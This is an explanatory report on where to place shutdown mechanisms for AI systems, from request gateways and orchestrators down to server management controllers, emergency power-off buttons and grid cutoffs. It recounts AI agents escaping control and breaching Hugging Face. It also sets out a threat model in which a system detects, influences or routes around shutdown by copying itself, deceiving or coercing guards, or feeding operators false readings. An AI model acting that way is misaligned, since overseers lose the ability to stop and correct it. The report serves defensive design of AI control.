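# Where to place a shutdown mechanism in the architecture of an AI system

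## What a shutdown has to stop, and the three questions to ask of it

A shutdown mechanism for an AI system lets people halt the system when it is doing harm or seems about to. Newspapers and legislators mostly call it a "kill switch", while researchers often call it an "off-switch". The idea comes from heavy industry, where refineries and chemical plants have long had automatic equipment that halts a process when it leaves safe limits. Unlike a refinery, which stands in one place, a large AI model runs on many machines at once, often in more than one building, and anyone with a stored copy and suitable hardware can start it again. In short, there is no single plug to pull (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

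AI shutdown became a political issue in 2026. AI agents escaped their controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures afterwards. On 23 July, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers want kill switches but leave unclear who would use them and what they would shut off. What a switch would shut off is the more basic question, because nobody can say who should control it without knowing that.

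Published definitions only partly settle what a shutdown has to stop. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than a hundred participants, defines an off-switch as a mechanism that allows "the effective shutdown of a system". Its glossary defines a system as the whole product, meaning one or more models plus whatever surrounds them, such as a user interface or a content filter. Under that wording, a company could take the product offline and claim to have shut the system down while leaving the model running. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event already under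 way. That is closer to what an operator needs, but it leaves open which processes there are to shut down.

### From a request down to the power supply

When a user types a question, it arrives at the API gateway, the entry point that checks requests from users and programs and forwards them to a model. The orchestrator, which runs behind the gateway, is software that starts jobs, places them on servers, restarts the ones that crash and stops the ones nobody needs. It has already placed running copies of the model, called instances, on several servers, and the question goes to one of them.

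The server is a computer in a rack, unusual mainly for its accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs. The model consists of weights, a very large set of learned numbers stored as files. The server must load the weights into the accelerators' memory before the instance can answer anything. Losing power erases that memory but not the stored files. Engineers call computing an answer from the weights "inference", a term that also appears in legislation.

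Firmware sits beneath the software that people normally deal with. It is low-level code, stored in each device, that starts and controls the hardware. Most server boards also carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can monitor, reset and power off the server even when the main processor has frozen. The electrical supply is the next layer down: the server's own power supply, the rack's distribution equipment, the room's breakers, the batteries that carry the load when the mains fails (an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS), usually generators to take over from the batteries, and the grid.

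Operators can interrupt the system at any of these layers, and the layer where they do so is the shutdown point. Shutdown points range from low, near the power supply, to high, near the user.

Feldgoise and colleagues divide the same ground into "intervention levels", from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act in the digital world. Each level has one or more owners, who have technical control and can carry out an order, and who need not be the company that developed the model. Owners can act narrowly or broadly. At the infrastructure level, they can disconnect one chip or an entire data center; at the network level, they can block a single address temporarily or cut the connections between many. The paper notes in a footnote that the levels do not map cleanly onto the technical stack. This matters little to a policymaker who needs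 to know whom to contact. But it is better to keep the layers separate when asking whether a mechanism would hold against the system it has to stop, because a chip that checks for permission and a breaker in the basement fall under one level but have quite different weaknesses.

### A small deployment

In a hypothetical deployment, tiny by industry standards, a company runs one model at two sites, A and B. Each site has 32 servers with eight accelerators each, for a total of 64 servers and 512 accelerators. To keep the arithmetic simple, one instance fills one server, so 64 instances run when the service is busy. Each site also keeps the weights in storage.

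One program that uses this service is an agent, in which the model works through a long task step by step, using tools. The agent holds credentials (passwords and digital keys) for an email account, a code repository and a cloud provider that rents out computers by the hour. Every agent includes ordinary software, called the harness, that passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model. The harness may run on a different machine from the model, and successive steps of one task may go to different instances.

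Suppose somebody now wants to stop the agent. Ending one instance leaves 63 others, and the harness can send the agent's next step to any of them. Ending the service at the gateway blocks every user, and also blocks the agent if its requests come through the gateway. But all 64 instances still hold the weights and will compute for anything inside the company's network that sends them work. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives lists stopping inference and terminating user access as separate capabilities that a company must maintain, along with suspending a particular account and shutting the technology down altogether.

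Stopping every copy is a much larger job. In the example, it means shutting down both sites and then making sure that nobody starts the stored weights again. If a customer, a thief or a public release has put the weights on other machines, those copies have to be stopped too. In an interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and a global one almost impossible. Both judgments seem right. Vermeer adds that local interventions could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

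Even a complete stop does not undo what the agent has already set in motion. Emails have been sent, a computer rented from the cloud provider keeps running whatever program the agent put on it, and credentials stay valid until someone revokes them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists revoking security tokens and keys first among the things such a switch can do. Revoking credentials prevents further actions with them but does not reverse earlier actions, such as sending emails.

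Stopping a system can also cause harm. Song and colleagues give the example of a system driving a vehicle, where something has to take over the task. They count that handover, along with the distributed nature of systems, among the reasons shutdown is hard.

How far a shutdown has to go depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer of a commercial model with an agent that has left its contained environment without the operator noticing. A company could stop the customer with address filtering or access restrictions. The escaped agent may call for several broader interventions at once, which would require more coordination between their owners and cause more disruption for everyone else.

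People also use "shut down" for three actions that differ in what remains afterwards. Pausing halts the work and keeps its state, so it can resume where it left off. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this with training after the Hugging Face breach. Stopping ends the instance and discards its working state, but the weights stay in storage and a new instance can start from them in minutes or hours. Deleting removes the weights themselves, including backups. The House bill would in effect forbid deletion after an emergency order, because the company would have to preserve both the weights and the telemetry (the recorded data about what the system did). Investigators would want both preserved, but a company that fully complied with a shutdown order would still have a model it could restart.

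### Trigger, decision, command path, shutdown point

Industrial engineers divide a shutdown mechanism into parts before they judge it. The glossary entry *safety instrumented system* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists the parts as sensors, logic solvers and final control elements, which together bring a process to a safe state when it violates conditions set in advance. IBM's *safety instrumented system* gives the example of a chemical reactor, where a dangerous reading causes the equipment to close valves and stop the inflow of material. The sensor takes the reading, the logic solver determines whether it requires a shutdown, and the valves are the final control elements.

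An AI shutdown has the same parts under other names. The trigger is the signal that something is wrong. In the decision, a person or a program judges whether the signal warrants a stop. The shutdown point corresponds to the valve. In a chemical plant, the connection between solver and valve may be a dedicated line across the site, but an order to stop an AI system may have to travel through several companies' networks, so this report gives the route its own name, the command path.

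| Mechanism | Trigger | Decision | Command path | Shutdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor (IBM) | Sensor reading | Logic solver | Signal line | Valve |
| OpenAI's procedure (Fortune) | Alert from an automated monitor | Staff, within 30 minutes | Staff order to the software running the job | Training run or evaluation |
| Keep-alive signal (Hall) | Whatever persuades the authorities to withhold approval | The authorities | A message to each chip every minute | The chip |
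| Power button in a server room | Something a person notices | The same person | A cable in the building | Circuit breakers |

OpenAI's procedure shows how much can depend on the parts before the shutdown point. An automated monitor follows the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer. According to Fortune, the monitor should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour may therefore pass between detection and pause, which is a long time for software. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, so an hour would have been quick enough in that case.

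A shutdown may also never be triggered because nobody notices the attack. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and Axios reports that half of them escaped detection in every trial while only eight were caught in all ten.

The keep-alive signal in the table comes from Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He suggested to Hall that every data-center chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. The Center for a New American Security had proposed a related idea in 2024, a license that a chip needs in order to run. The keep-alive signal's shutdown point is about as low as a mechanism can get without acting on the power supply. But the message has to travel from an authority's office across public networks, into the data center and through the server to reach the chip, so the mechanism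 depends on every computer along that command path, including the one that issues the approvals.

Cutting a data center off the grid is a similar case. The power line is the lowest layer of the system, but the order to cut it may have to pass through institutions before it reaches a switch. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that if private firms refuse to act, the realistic route to a shutdown in the United States runs through the courts. Describing a mechanism as "at the hardware level" therefore covers only its last part.

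### When the signal does not arrive

The path that carries a shutdown command can break, by accident or deliberately. If the shutdown point stops the system only when it receives a command, a broken path leaves the system running. A fail-closed mechanism stops the system when it loses the signal, power or permission to run. Emergency stop buttons on factory machines commonly work this way. Current flows constantly through the button's circuit, and the machine stops if someone presses the button or the wire is cut.

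A dead man's switch is a fail-closed mechanism that stops the system unless approval keeps arriving. Trains have had them for a century, as a handle or pedal that the driver must hold down. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal is a dead man's switch for chips. The known weakness of these switches is that approval can continue when no one is giving it. In 2003, near Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body held the pedal down until the train crashed. Railways now add vigilance devices, which make the driver respond to a prompt at intervals. A chip that needs a message every minute is prone to the same fault, because no one will sit and approve once a minute. A program will send the messages instead, so the safeguard will depend on how closely the people who can interrupt that program are watching.

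Fail-closed designs have a drawback too. If the approving office suffers a network outage, every chip that depends on it stops, along with any hospital or utility systems running on those chips. Operators have good reason to resist that, which may be why so many emergency arrangements rely on a person to act. OpenAI's procedure is only partly fail-closed. Its rule requires a pause if an alarm is unresolved, but staff have to carry out the pause, so the run continues if nobody responds. The company says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not depend on staff.

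The remaining design choice is the route a stop order takes. An out-of-band mechanism uses a separate channel from the running workload. In the two-site deployment, a stop order is in-band if it travels over the network the agent's tools use, and out-of-band if it reaches the management controllers over their own cabling. Industrial practice requires more separation than a second cable provides. IEEE's *Safety Systems* describes safety systems as a layer independent of ordinary process control, and LMU's *Safety Systems* (2026), a set of course notes, extends the separation to hardware, software, networks and personnel, including different maintenance teams. By that standard, a shutdown network is poorly separated if its administrators use the same passwords as everyone else.

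### Perceive, influence, route around

A shutdown mechanism in a chemical plant has to work despite heat, corrosion and human error. A designer working on a capable AI system has to consider that it, unlike a reactor, may learn about the mechanism and act on what it learns. Three questions cover most of the possible consequences.

Can the system perceive the mechanism? It can if information about the mechanism reaches it through any input: training data, instructions, a message, or a file that its tools can open. Companies train models on public text that often mentions circuit breakers and kill switches, so a model probably knows that such mechanisms exist. It may still not know whether someone has just ordered this particular system to stop. An agent with permission to read the orchestrator's logs can easily find a scheduled stop there. It would have more difficulty detecting a technician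 walking towards a breaker in a room with no camera or sensor connected to the model. Designers can make perception harder on purpose. Song and colleagues suggest splitting a goal-directed system into parts that do narrow tasks and have no direct knowledge of each other, though they say that little empirical work exists on how controllable such designs are.

Influence is the ability to change whether or how the mechanism works, and it can apply to any of the four parts. A trigger that relies on the model's own output is easy for the model to influence. Fortune notes research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise it. No output of the model can affect a mechanical breaker with no data connection. Most products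 fall between these two cases. TechTarget describes the kill switch for agents as a separate control plane outside the model's reasoning loop, which keeps the agent from overriding it. This separation helps, but the agent's permissions may still let it reach a control outside the loop, so they need checking as well. The system can also influence the people who make the decision through what it tells them. Influence is the House bill's main concern too, and its list of reportable incidents includes sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. Training a model to accept shutdown is meant to keep a system that has some influence from using it.

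Routing around a mechanism means carrying on without the part that was stopped, which requires no cunning and often no awareness. Data centers have backup power so that they survive a grid failure, and Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Routing around would be hard if every suitable chip in the world needed a permission and all of them lost it together, since there would be no other hardware to move to. No such regime exists, and the Center for a New American Security's proposal, as Axios summarises it, would need countries to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips carry the mechanism.

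A single device can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose site A has an emergency power off button on the wall, which cuts the electricity to the computer room at once. The model has no input that would show someone reaching for the button, and if the circuit is purely electrical, the model cannot alter it either. Pressing the button ends 32 instances and clears the weights from 256 accelerators. But another 32 instances keep answering users at site B, which has its own copy of the weights in storage, and the gateway sends them site A's users because engineers designed it to do so when a site fails.

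## Cutting the electricity: chip, rack, room and grid

The emergency power off button at site A breaks a supply line that runs from a power station to a chip. People can break that line in many other places, and small differences in position have large effects. A breaker on the computers' side of the UPS stops 32 instances at once, while one a few metres away on the grid's side stops none.

### From the grid connection to the chip

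A large data center takes high-voltage power from a substation, and transformers reduce the voltage to a level the building can use. Switchgear, an assembly of heavy breakers and switches, selects either the utility's supply or the site's own generators. Between the switchgear and the computers, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the computers running until the generators start. A diesel generator takes several seconds or more to start, while a server's own power supply stores enough energy for only about a fiftieth of a second.

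NERC's *Incident Review*, a 2025 report from the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three common UPS designs. In a centralised design, each unit carries 2 to 5 megawatts and switches the load to a bank of batteries that last just long enough to start a generator. A decentralised design puts many units of 3 to 4 kilowatts each in the racks. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to keep the power flowing while a clutch engages a diesel engine.

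After a centralised or rotary UPS, distribution units split the supply into circuits for the racks, and strips of outlets inside each rack feed the servers. Each server's power supplies turn alternating current into low-voltage direct current. Regulators next to each accelerator then lower the voltage to around one volt. Engineers call each regulated supply a voltage rail.

Suppose the racks in the two-site deployment hold four servers each, which makes eight racks per site. A server with eight recent accelerators draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so site A's 32 servers need about 320 kilowatts, not counting cooling. One centralised UPS of the size NERC describes could supply several times that load.

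| Where the cut falls | What stops | How soon | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage rail of one accelerator | One instance, because each accelerator holds a share of the model | Milliseconds | 63 instances |
| All power supplies of one server | One instance | A fraction of a second | 63 instances |
| Both feeds to one rack | Four instances | A fraction of a second, or minutes if the rack has its own batteries | 60 instances |
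| UPS output at site A | 32 instances | A fraction of a second | 32 instances at site B |
| Utility feed to site A | Nothing, while the generators have fuel | The UPS takes over at once | All 64 instances |

The table refers to both feeds to a rack because servers of this kind usually draw on two separate circuits, and they keep running if only one is cut. None of the cuts listed erases the stored weights, so site A can load the model again once the power returns.

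Firmware controls the regulators that supply individual voltage rails, and operators usually switch off a single server remotely by sending a command to its management controller. Both methods therefore depend on the server's own low-level electronics. The smallest cut a person can make by hand, with no computer involved, is at the rack.

### The red button by the door

In the United States, the rules for the emergency power off (EPO) button come from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NEC), which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* quotes the central paragraph, 645.10. A room under this article must have "a means" to disconnect all its electronic equipment and a similar means to disconnect its dedicated heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The second disconnect must also close the fire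 and smoke dampers, the flaps that seal the air ducts. The controls must be within easy reach at the principal exit doors. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* notes that lighting can stay on.

The requirement has changed little since at least 2008. The wording from that year, which Solar365 reproduces, also lets the designer divide a room into zones with a disconnect for each. California's workplace safety rules include a version under the heading *Disconnecting Means* in the California Code of Regulations. A recent NFPA draft applies 645.10 to modular (prefabricated) data centers.

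Fire is the main reason for these rules. Lamendola's *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* explains that the code needs a special article for computer rooms partly because a UPS or generator keeps such a room live after firefighters shut off the building's main supply. Anyone who then sprays water on the equipment, or reaches into it to free a colleague, risks electrocution. Air conditioning adds to the danger by feeding air to the fire and spreading smoke.

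The companion standard, NFPA 75, covers fire protection for information technology equipment, including requirements for alarms and for water and gas suppression. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) traces the standard to a 1959 fire in a Pentagon data center, which started because someone had stored magnetic tape too close to a light bulb. Article 645 applies only to rooms that meet a list of conditions. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, these include a fire-resistant enclosure, dedicated air conditioning, access limited to the people who run the equipment, and the disconnect itself.

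Because of this history, the EPO is more useful for stopping an AI system than its age suggests. It is designed to override the rest of the data center's electrical system, nearly all of which exists to keep the computers running. The EPO has to cut the UPS output, because if it cut only the utility feed, the UPS would keep supplying power and firefighters would face the same electrical hazard.

A room's EPO button may not disconnect batteries closer to the servers. One of IBM's server manuals, *Unit emergency power off*, describes a machine with its own EPO switch and an optional internal battery. If the installer connects the room's EPO to the machine's, pressing the room button also disconnects that battery. In a modern AI hall with rack-level UPS units, a room button that opened only the breakers upstream of those units would leave the servers running until the UPS batteries ran down.

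NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US agencies choose their safeguards, includes a control called "Emergency Shutoff" (PE-10). As Open Security Architecture reproduces it, PE-10 requires organisations to be able to shut off power to a system or to individual components in an emergency, to put the switches where authorised personnel can reach them, and to protect the shutoff from unauthorised activation. Each organisation chooses the systems and the switch locations. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, sets the location itself. Its version, as given in Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)*, requires labelled, covered switches near more than one exit.

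A button that is quick to reach is also easier to press by mistake, and most of the practical advice is about balancing speed against that risk. UpGuard's *PE-10* recommends covers, breakable seals or keyed guards, as long as they do not slow anyone down in a real emergency. It also recommends functional tests, yearly training and an inventory of which systems each switch controls. Because a full test stops everything in the room, UpGuard advises testing only during planned maintenance. At UC San Diego, the computer science department's server room has a covered button at each exit. The department asks anyone who sees a danger to find its staff first and to press the button only if nobody is available.

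All of these instructions are written for a danger to people or property inside the room. An AI system attacking a hospital's network from the data hall may produce none of the signs that the person at the button was trained to recognize. If an operator intends to use the EPO for such an event, it has to include this use in its procedures beforehand and name the person who can order the shutdown.

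### Why many operators do without one

Many data centers have no EPO. According to EC&M, the 2011 edition of the code made explicit that Article 645 is optional and allowed more flexibility in the disconnect controls where operations are "critical". Designers who follow the article get easier wiring rules, especially under a raised floor. Those who don't need these rules can follow the code's general chapters, which require no EPO. *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* describes IT managers as dreading the button because they see it as a single point of failure in a network that is supposed to have none.

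Their dread has some basis, since TechTarget reports that accidental presses have historically been a major cause of data center outages, usually because someone mistook the emergency power off (EPO) button for the one that opens the door. It recommends a lift-up cover with a built-in alarm.

The best-known recent case is the New York subway, whose rail control center lost power on 29 August 2021. *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, Huff's message to a mailing list for network engineers, quotes the official findings. Investigators concluded from the equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment that somebody had most likely pressed the emergency power off (EPO) button. The button had no protective cover that day and still had none when they inspected it. Huff adds a story from an insurance company about 25 years earlier. During an elementary school visit, an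 operator stood between the children and the mainframe to protect it, leaned back, and hit its EPO button with his body.

The data on what such accidents cost is weaker than the anecdotes. *Tips on Avoiding Emergency Power Off Disconnects in a Data Center* (2012), a blog post, reports a survey of 453 people responsible for US data centers. Of those who had an unplanned outage in the previous two years, 51% blamed at least one on "Accidental EPO/Human Error", a category so broad that the button's share of it could be small. Emerson (2016), which makes power equipment, surveyed 63 organisations with the Ponemon Institute and put the average cost of an unplanned outage at nearly $9,000 a minute. The consultancy BRG, in *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, cites a 2025 report in which one in five respondents said their last significant outage cost more than $1 million. None of these costs is specific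 to EPO accidents, but they explain why an operator with a choice would rather leave the button out, and why a policy that assumes every data center has one would be wrong about some of them.

Operators without an EPO can still cut the power by having electricians open the breakers on the UPS output by hand. This takes longer, especially in a large building or at night, and requires somebody who knows which breakers to open.

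### Immediate and orderly stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also a controlled halt, but the power stays on afterwards. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stop functions, allows only categories 0 and 1. It also requires that resetting the emergency stop does not by itself restart the machine.

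Neither standard covers server rooms, but the categories carry over well. An EPO is a category 0 stop. An orderly shutdown, in which jobs save their progress and write their last logs before the servers power off, corresponds to category 1. A pause that leaves the model loaded and the servers running, like OpenAI's pause in training, corresponds to category 2. By ISO 13850's reasoning, a pause would not qualify as an emergency stop, because only software prevents the system from taking its next step.

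IBM's manual warns that using the EPO destroys all volatile data, which in an AI system includes the instance's working state and any logs not yet written to disk. Some of this data is telemetry that the House bill would have companies preserve. TechTarget notes that restarting also takes longer after an abrupt cut because the computers did not shut down properly. A training run has to resume from its last checkpoint, the most recent saved copy of the weights.

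An orderly stop, by contrast, gives the system more time, seconds for a single server and perhaps many minutes for a large training job, and relies on software that may itself be part of the problem. Machine builders commonly add a timer that cuts the power after a set time, whether or not the machine has signalled that it has stopped. A category 1 stop seems clearly preferable when the operator still trusts the software. If the operator no longer trusts it, the saved logs are less useful because the system may have written them.

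### When the utility feed goes

Cutting a data center off the grid is the least effective of these measures, though it sounds the most thorough. Colgan and colleagues make it the last of six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped control, after shutdown by the data center's operator and forced disconnection from the network. They call it the least precise and costliest step, and say it might fail if backup power keeps the facility running or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction. They cite two disturbances as evidence on backup power, and Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has had at least four like them since 2024.

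The earliest began at about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic equipment tried three times from each end to restore the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid still lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own controls had moved this load to backup power, and NERC found that no utility equipment had disconnected any of it.

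Many of those controls count voltage dips and typically switch the site to its backup supply after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until a person reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. A similar event on 17 February 2025 was about the same size.

The largest came on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a timeline from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic states, and preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. At 7:56 a.m. a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. Within half a minute, data centers drawing almost 3,000 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group drawing roughly 1,100 megawatts to disconnect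 about a minute later. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 megawatts. Customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the operating committee of the grid operator PJM, complained that the data centers were too sensitive and disconnected too early. But Power Magazine called the switch to backup inside each building "a clean success". The equipment had kept the computers running without grid power, as it was designed to do.

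In both July events the data centers disconnected themselves from the grid, which remained available for them to reconnect. A substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 was closer to a deliberate cut, because the outside supply failed. According to *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Centers’ Polluting Generators*, an Inside Climate News article reprinted by Royal Examiner, the diesel generators ran for four or five days. Such long runs are rare. Most operators told Virginia's legislative researchers that each site had had at most two minor outages in two years, nearly all of them lasting between one and five hours. It is therefore uncertain how a data center would fare after weeks on diesel, and the outcome would depend on fuel deliveries. That uncertainty matters little for a shutdown meant to work in minutes, because generators can keep a data center running for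 the first few days.

Public authorities do tell data centers to leave the grid, but to avoid blackouts rather than to shut the data centers down. During the heat of 2026, the US Energy Department repeatedly let grid operators push data centers onto their own generators, including six times for PJM between May and July, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. On 2 July PJM warned large customers to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, according to S&P Global, but in the end it did not make them do so, E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* reports. A Texas law lets utilities cut off large users when demand is excessive, according to GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid*. The federal orders rely on backup generators to keep the computing going, so officials who practised using these orders would be learning the wrong procedure for an AI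 emergency.

A growing number of sites depend little on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to rely mainly on power generated on site. When a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it ran on backup diesel.

Size is also an obstacle, both for very large sites and for very small ones. Disconnecting a very large site suddenly affects everyone else on the grid, because the abrupt loss of demand raises frequency and voltage. After such a loss in July 2026, PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. An order to cut off a multi-gigawatt campus all at once could cause the same disturbance and make neighbouring data centers switch to their generators.

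Running a model takes far less computing than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so an escaped system could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have produced it. NERC's draft rules, as Wharton summarises them, would register the owners and operators of computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more. Site A in the example draws less than a hundredth of that.

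A slow cut may also come too late. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), which covers the Brown paper, the court proceedings needed to disconnect a data center could give an agent time to copy itself. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their analysis deals with systems that cannot do this quickly. For those systems, someone must still stop the generators and isolate the UPS after a grid cut. Anyone who can do that is already inside the building or has the operator's help, and could use the EPO or the output breakers instead.

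### Wired buttons and networked breakers

Pressing the EPO button changes the state of a small control circuit, separate from the one that feeds the servers. A relay, which is an electrically operated switch, then trips the large breakers. This is the usual arrangement, and NFPA defines a "remote disconnect control" as a device and circuit that operate the disconnect through a relay. If the control circuit consists of a button, wires, a relay and a breaker, no computer is involved. According to IEEE, the code has also allowed the button to be outside the computer room since 2011. Distance does not affect security as long as the connection remains a dedicated wire.

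Many data centers have a second set of power controls that work over a network. Rack distribution units with switchable outlets measure the power each server draws and let an administrator turn servers off remotely. Building management systems monitor breakers, generators and cooling. Some operators link both to the software that runs the cluster, so that it can slow down or move jobs when power or cooling is short.

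This lets an administrator cut one rack and leave seven running, which an EPO cannot do, and act on site B from site A. The measurements then show whether the power is off. Investigators of the subway outage recommended that the control center keep its electrical monitoring active so that staff could see the state of the equipment. However, the command path now runs through switches, servers and user accounts, any of which can fail or be compromised.

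How easily an AI system can detect a power cut depends on where the cut is made. A failure of the utility feed is much easier to notice than someone pressing a wired button. UPS units commonly alert the servers when they switch to battery, so that software can save its work, and an agent with access to the monitoring system could read the same alert. Cutting the grid supply is therefore the easiest of these measures to detect, and it also leaves the most computers running. With networked breakers, a system with permission to read the building's power data can watch a shutdown proceed rack by rack.

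With a wired EPO, the system would have to act through people. Colgan and colleagues expect a capable system to try persuading, deceiving or coercing those who would otherwise order a shutdown. A guard who receives a convincing message that the alarm is a drill, for example, may leave the cover closed. With networked controls, they add, the system might also compromise the computers that carry the order or feed its operators false readings. Operators can reduce that risk by keeping power controls on a separate network, under accounts that no agent holds. This separation also helps meet PE-10, which requires protection against unauthorised activation, because an intruder may be able to open a breaker that a trusted administrator can open remotely. BRG sees outages increasingly arising where cybersecurity and physical infrastructure meet.

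An AI system can keep running through a power cut without doing anything itself, because generators take over from the grid and site B takes over from site A. Within a site, the orchestrator restarts a lost rack's instances on any servers that have room. To stop the whole deployment by cutting electricity, an operator therefore has to cut the power at both sites at nearly the same moment.

The design also has to specify what happens when the power returns. Many servers have a setting that starts them automatically when they receive power, which is convenient after an ordinary outage. If it is on, an electrician who resets the EPO at site A may bring back the servers, and the service software may then load the weights and start 32 instances without anyone having decided to restart them. A machine built to ISO 13850 would stay off until someone deliberately started it, but whether a server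 does so depends on a firmware setting.

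## Firmware and the server's management controller

The setting that restarts site A's servers when power returns and the firmware that reads it are both stored in memory that keeps its contents without electricity. Firmware is the first code to run when a server receives power. It tests and configures the processor, memory and attached devices, then loads the operating system. The orchestrator's software and the instance start only after that.

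Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, uses "platform" to mean the hardware and firmware beneath the operating system. The document is the public draft of SP 800-193, which NIST issued in final form in 2018. A platform can contain tens or hundreds of small controllers that run their own code, in drives, network cards, GPUs and even some fans and power supplies. Some of that code keeps running after the operating system starts, and much of it has privileges that ordinary software lacks.

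The management controller can switch off a whole server, and firmware in an accelerator could prevent it from computing without permission. Administrators already use management controllers to switch off servers every day, but the permission check comes from a research proposal.

### A second computer on the server board

The management controller has its own processor, memory and firmware, and usually its own network port. It runs on standby power, the small current a server's power supply delivers whenever it is plugged in. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, says these controllers operate separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down.

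The command path therefore bypasses the computer it stops. An order goes from an administrator's terminal over the management network to the controller, then over wires on the board to the circuits that switch the main power. On some servers, the controller can share a network port with the operating system, which saves a cable but means that only configuration separates the two channels.

Most controllers accept commands in one or both of two standard formats. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose specification Intel publishes, is older and uses short binary messages. Redfish, from the industry body DMTF, uses web requests, so an ordinary script can send the same command to many servers.

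openUBMC's *Chassis Control* (2025), a manual page for open-source controller firmware, lists the IPMI commands that power a server down, up, or off and on again. It describes power-down as an emergency command that does not first shut down the operating system cleanly. Redfish has separate orders for a graceful shutdown and a forced one. A design document from another open-source project, OpenBMC's *State Management and External Interfaces*, gives the meaning of the forced version as turning the unit off immediately.

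In a graceful shutdown, the controller sends a request to the operating system, which tells programs to finish and then powers down. A frozen operating system can't carry out the request, and a compromised one may ignore it. In a forced shutdown, the controller cuts the main power without relying on the operating system, much as a person does by holding the power button for several seconds.

Oracle tells users of its servers to try a graceful shutdown first. This advice suits maintenance better than an emergency in which the operator no longer trusts the software.

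Forcing the whole example deployment off takes 64 orders, which a script run from one desk can send to both sites in seconds. But IPMI's power-down only puts a server into a "soft off" state, in which the controller still accepts instructions, including one to power the server back up.

Other parts of the server may also stay on. According to NVIDIA, its BlueField network processor, which has its own operating system, cannot be fully powered off and goes into low-power standby instead. No large model will run there, but a dashboard that lists a server as "off" may be showing only the state of its main processor.

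Many controllers also have a watchdog timer, which software on the server must reset at regular intervals. openUBMC shows a sample configuration in which the server powers down if the timer runs out. This is a dead man's switch, but the signal that keeps the server on comes from the server's own software. It therefore shuts down a server that has frozen, but not one that runs normally while an agent on it does harm.

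### Making a shutdown last

In Redfish, the power-restore policy controls whether a server restarts after an outage. openUBMC's sample sets it to "LastState", which returns the server to its power state before the outage. Servers at site A will therefore restart when power returns if they were running when someone pressed the EPO button, but will stay off if the controllers had already forced them off.

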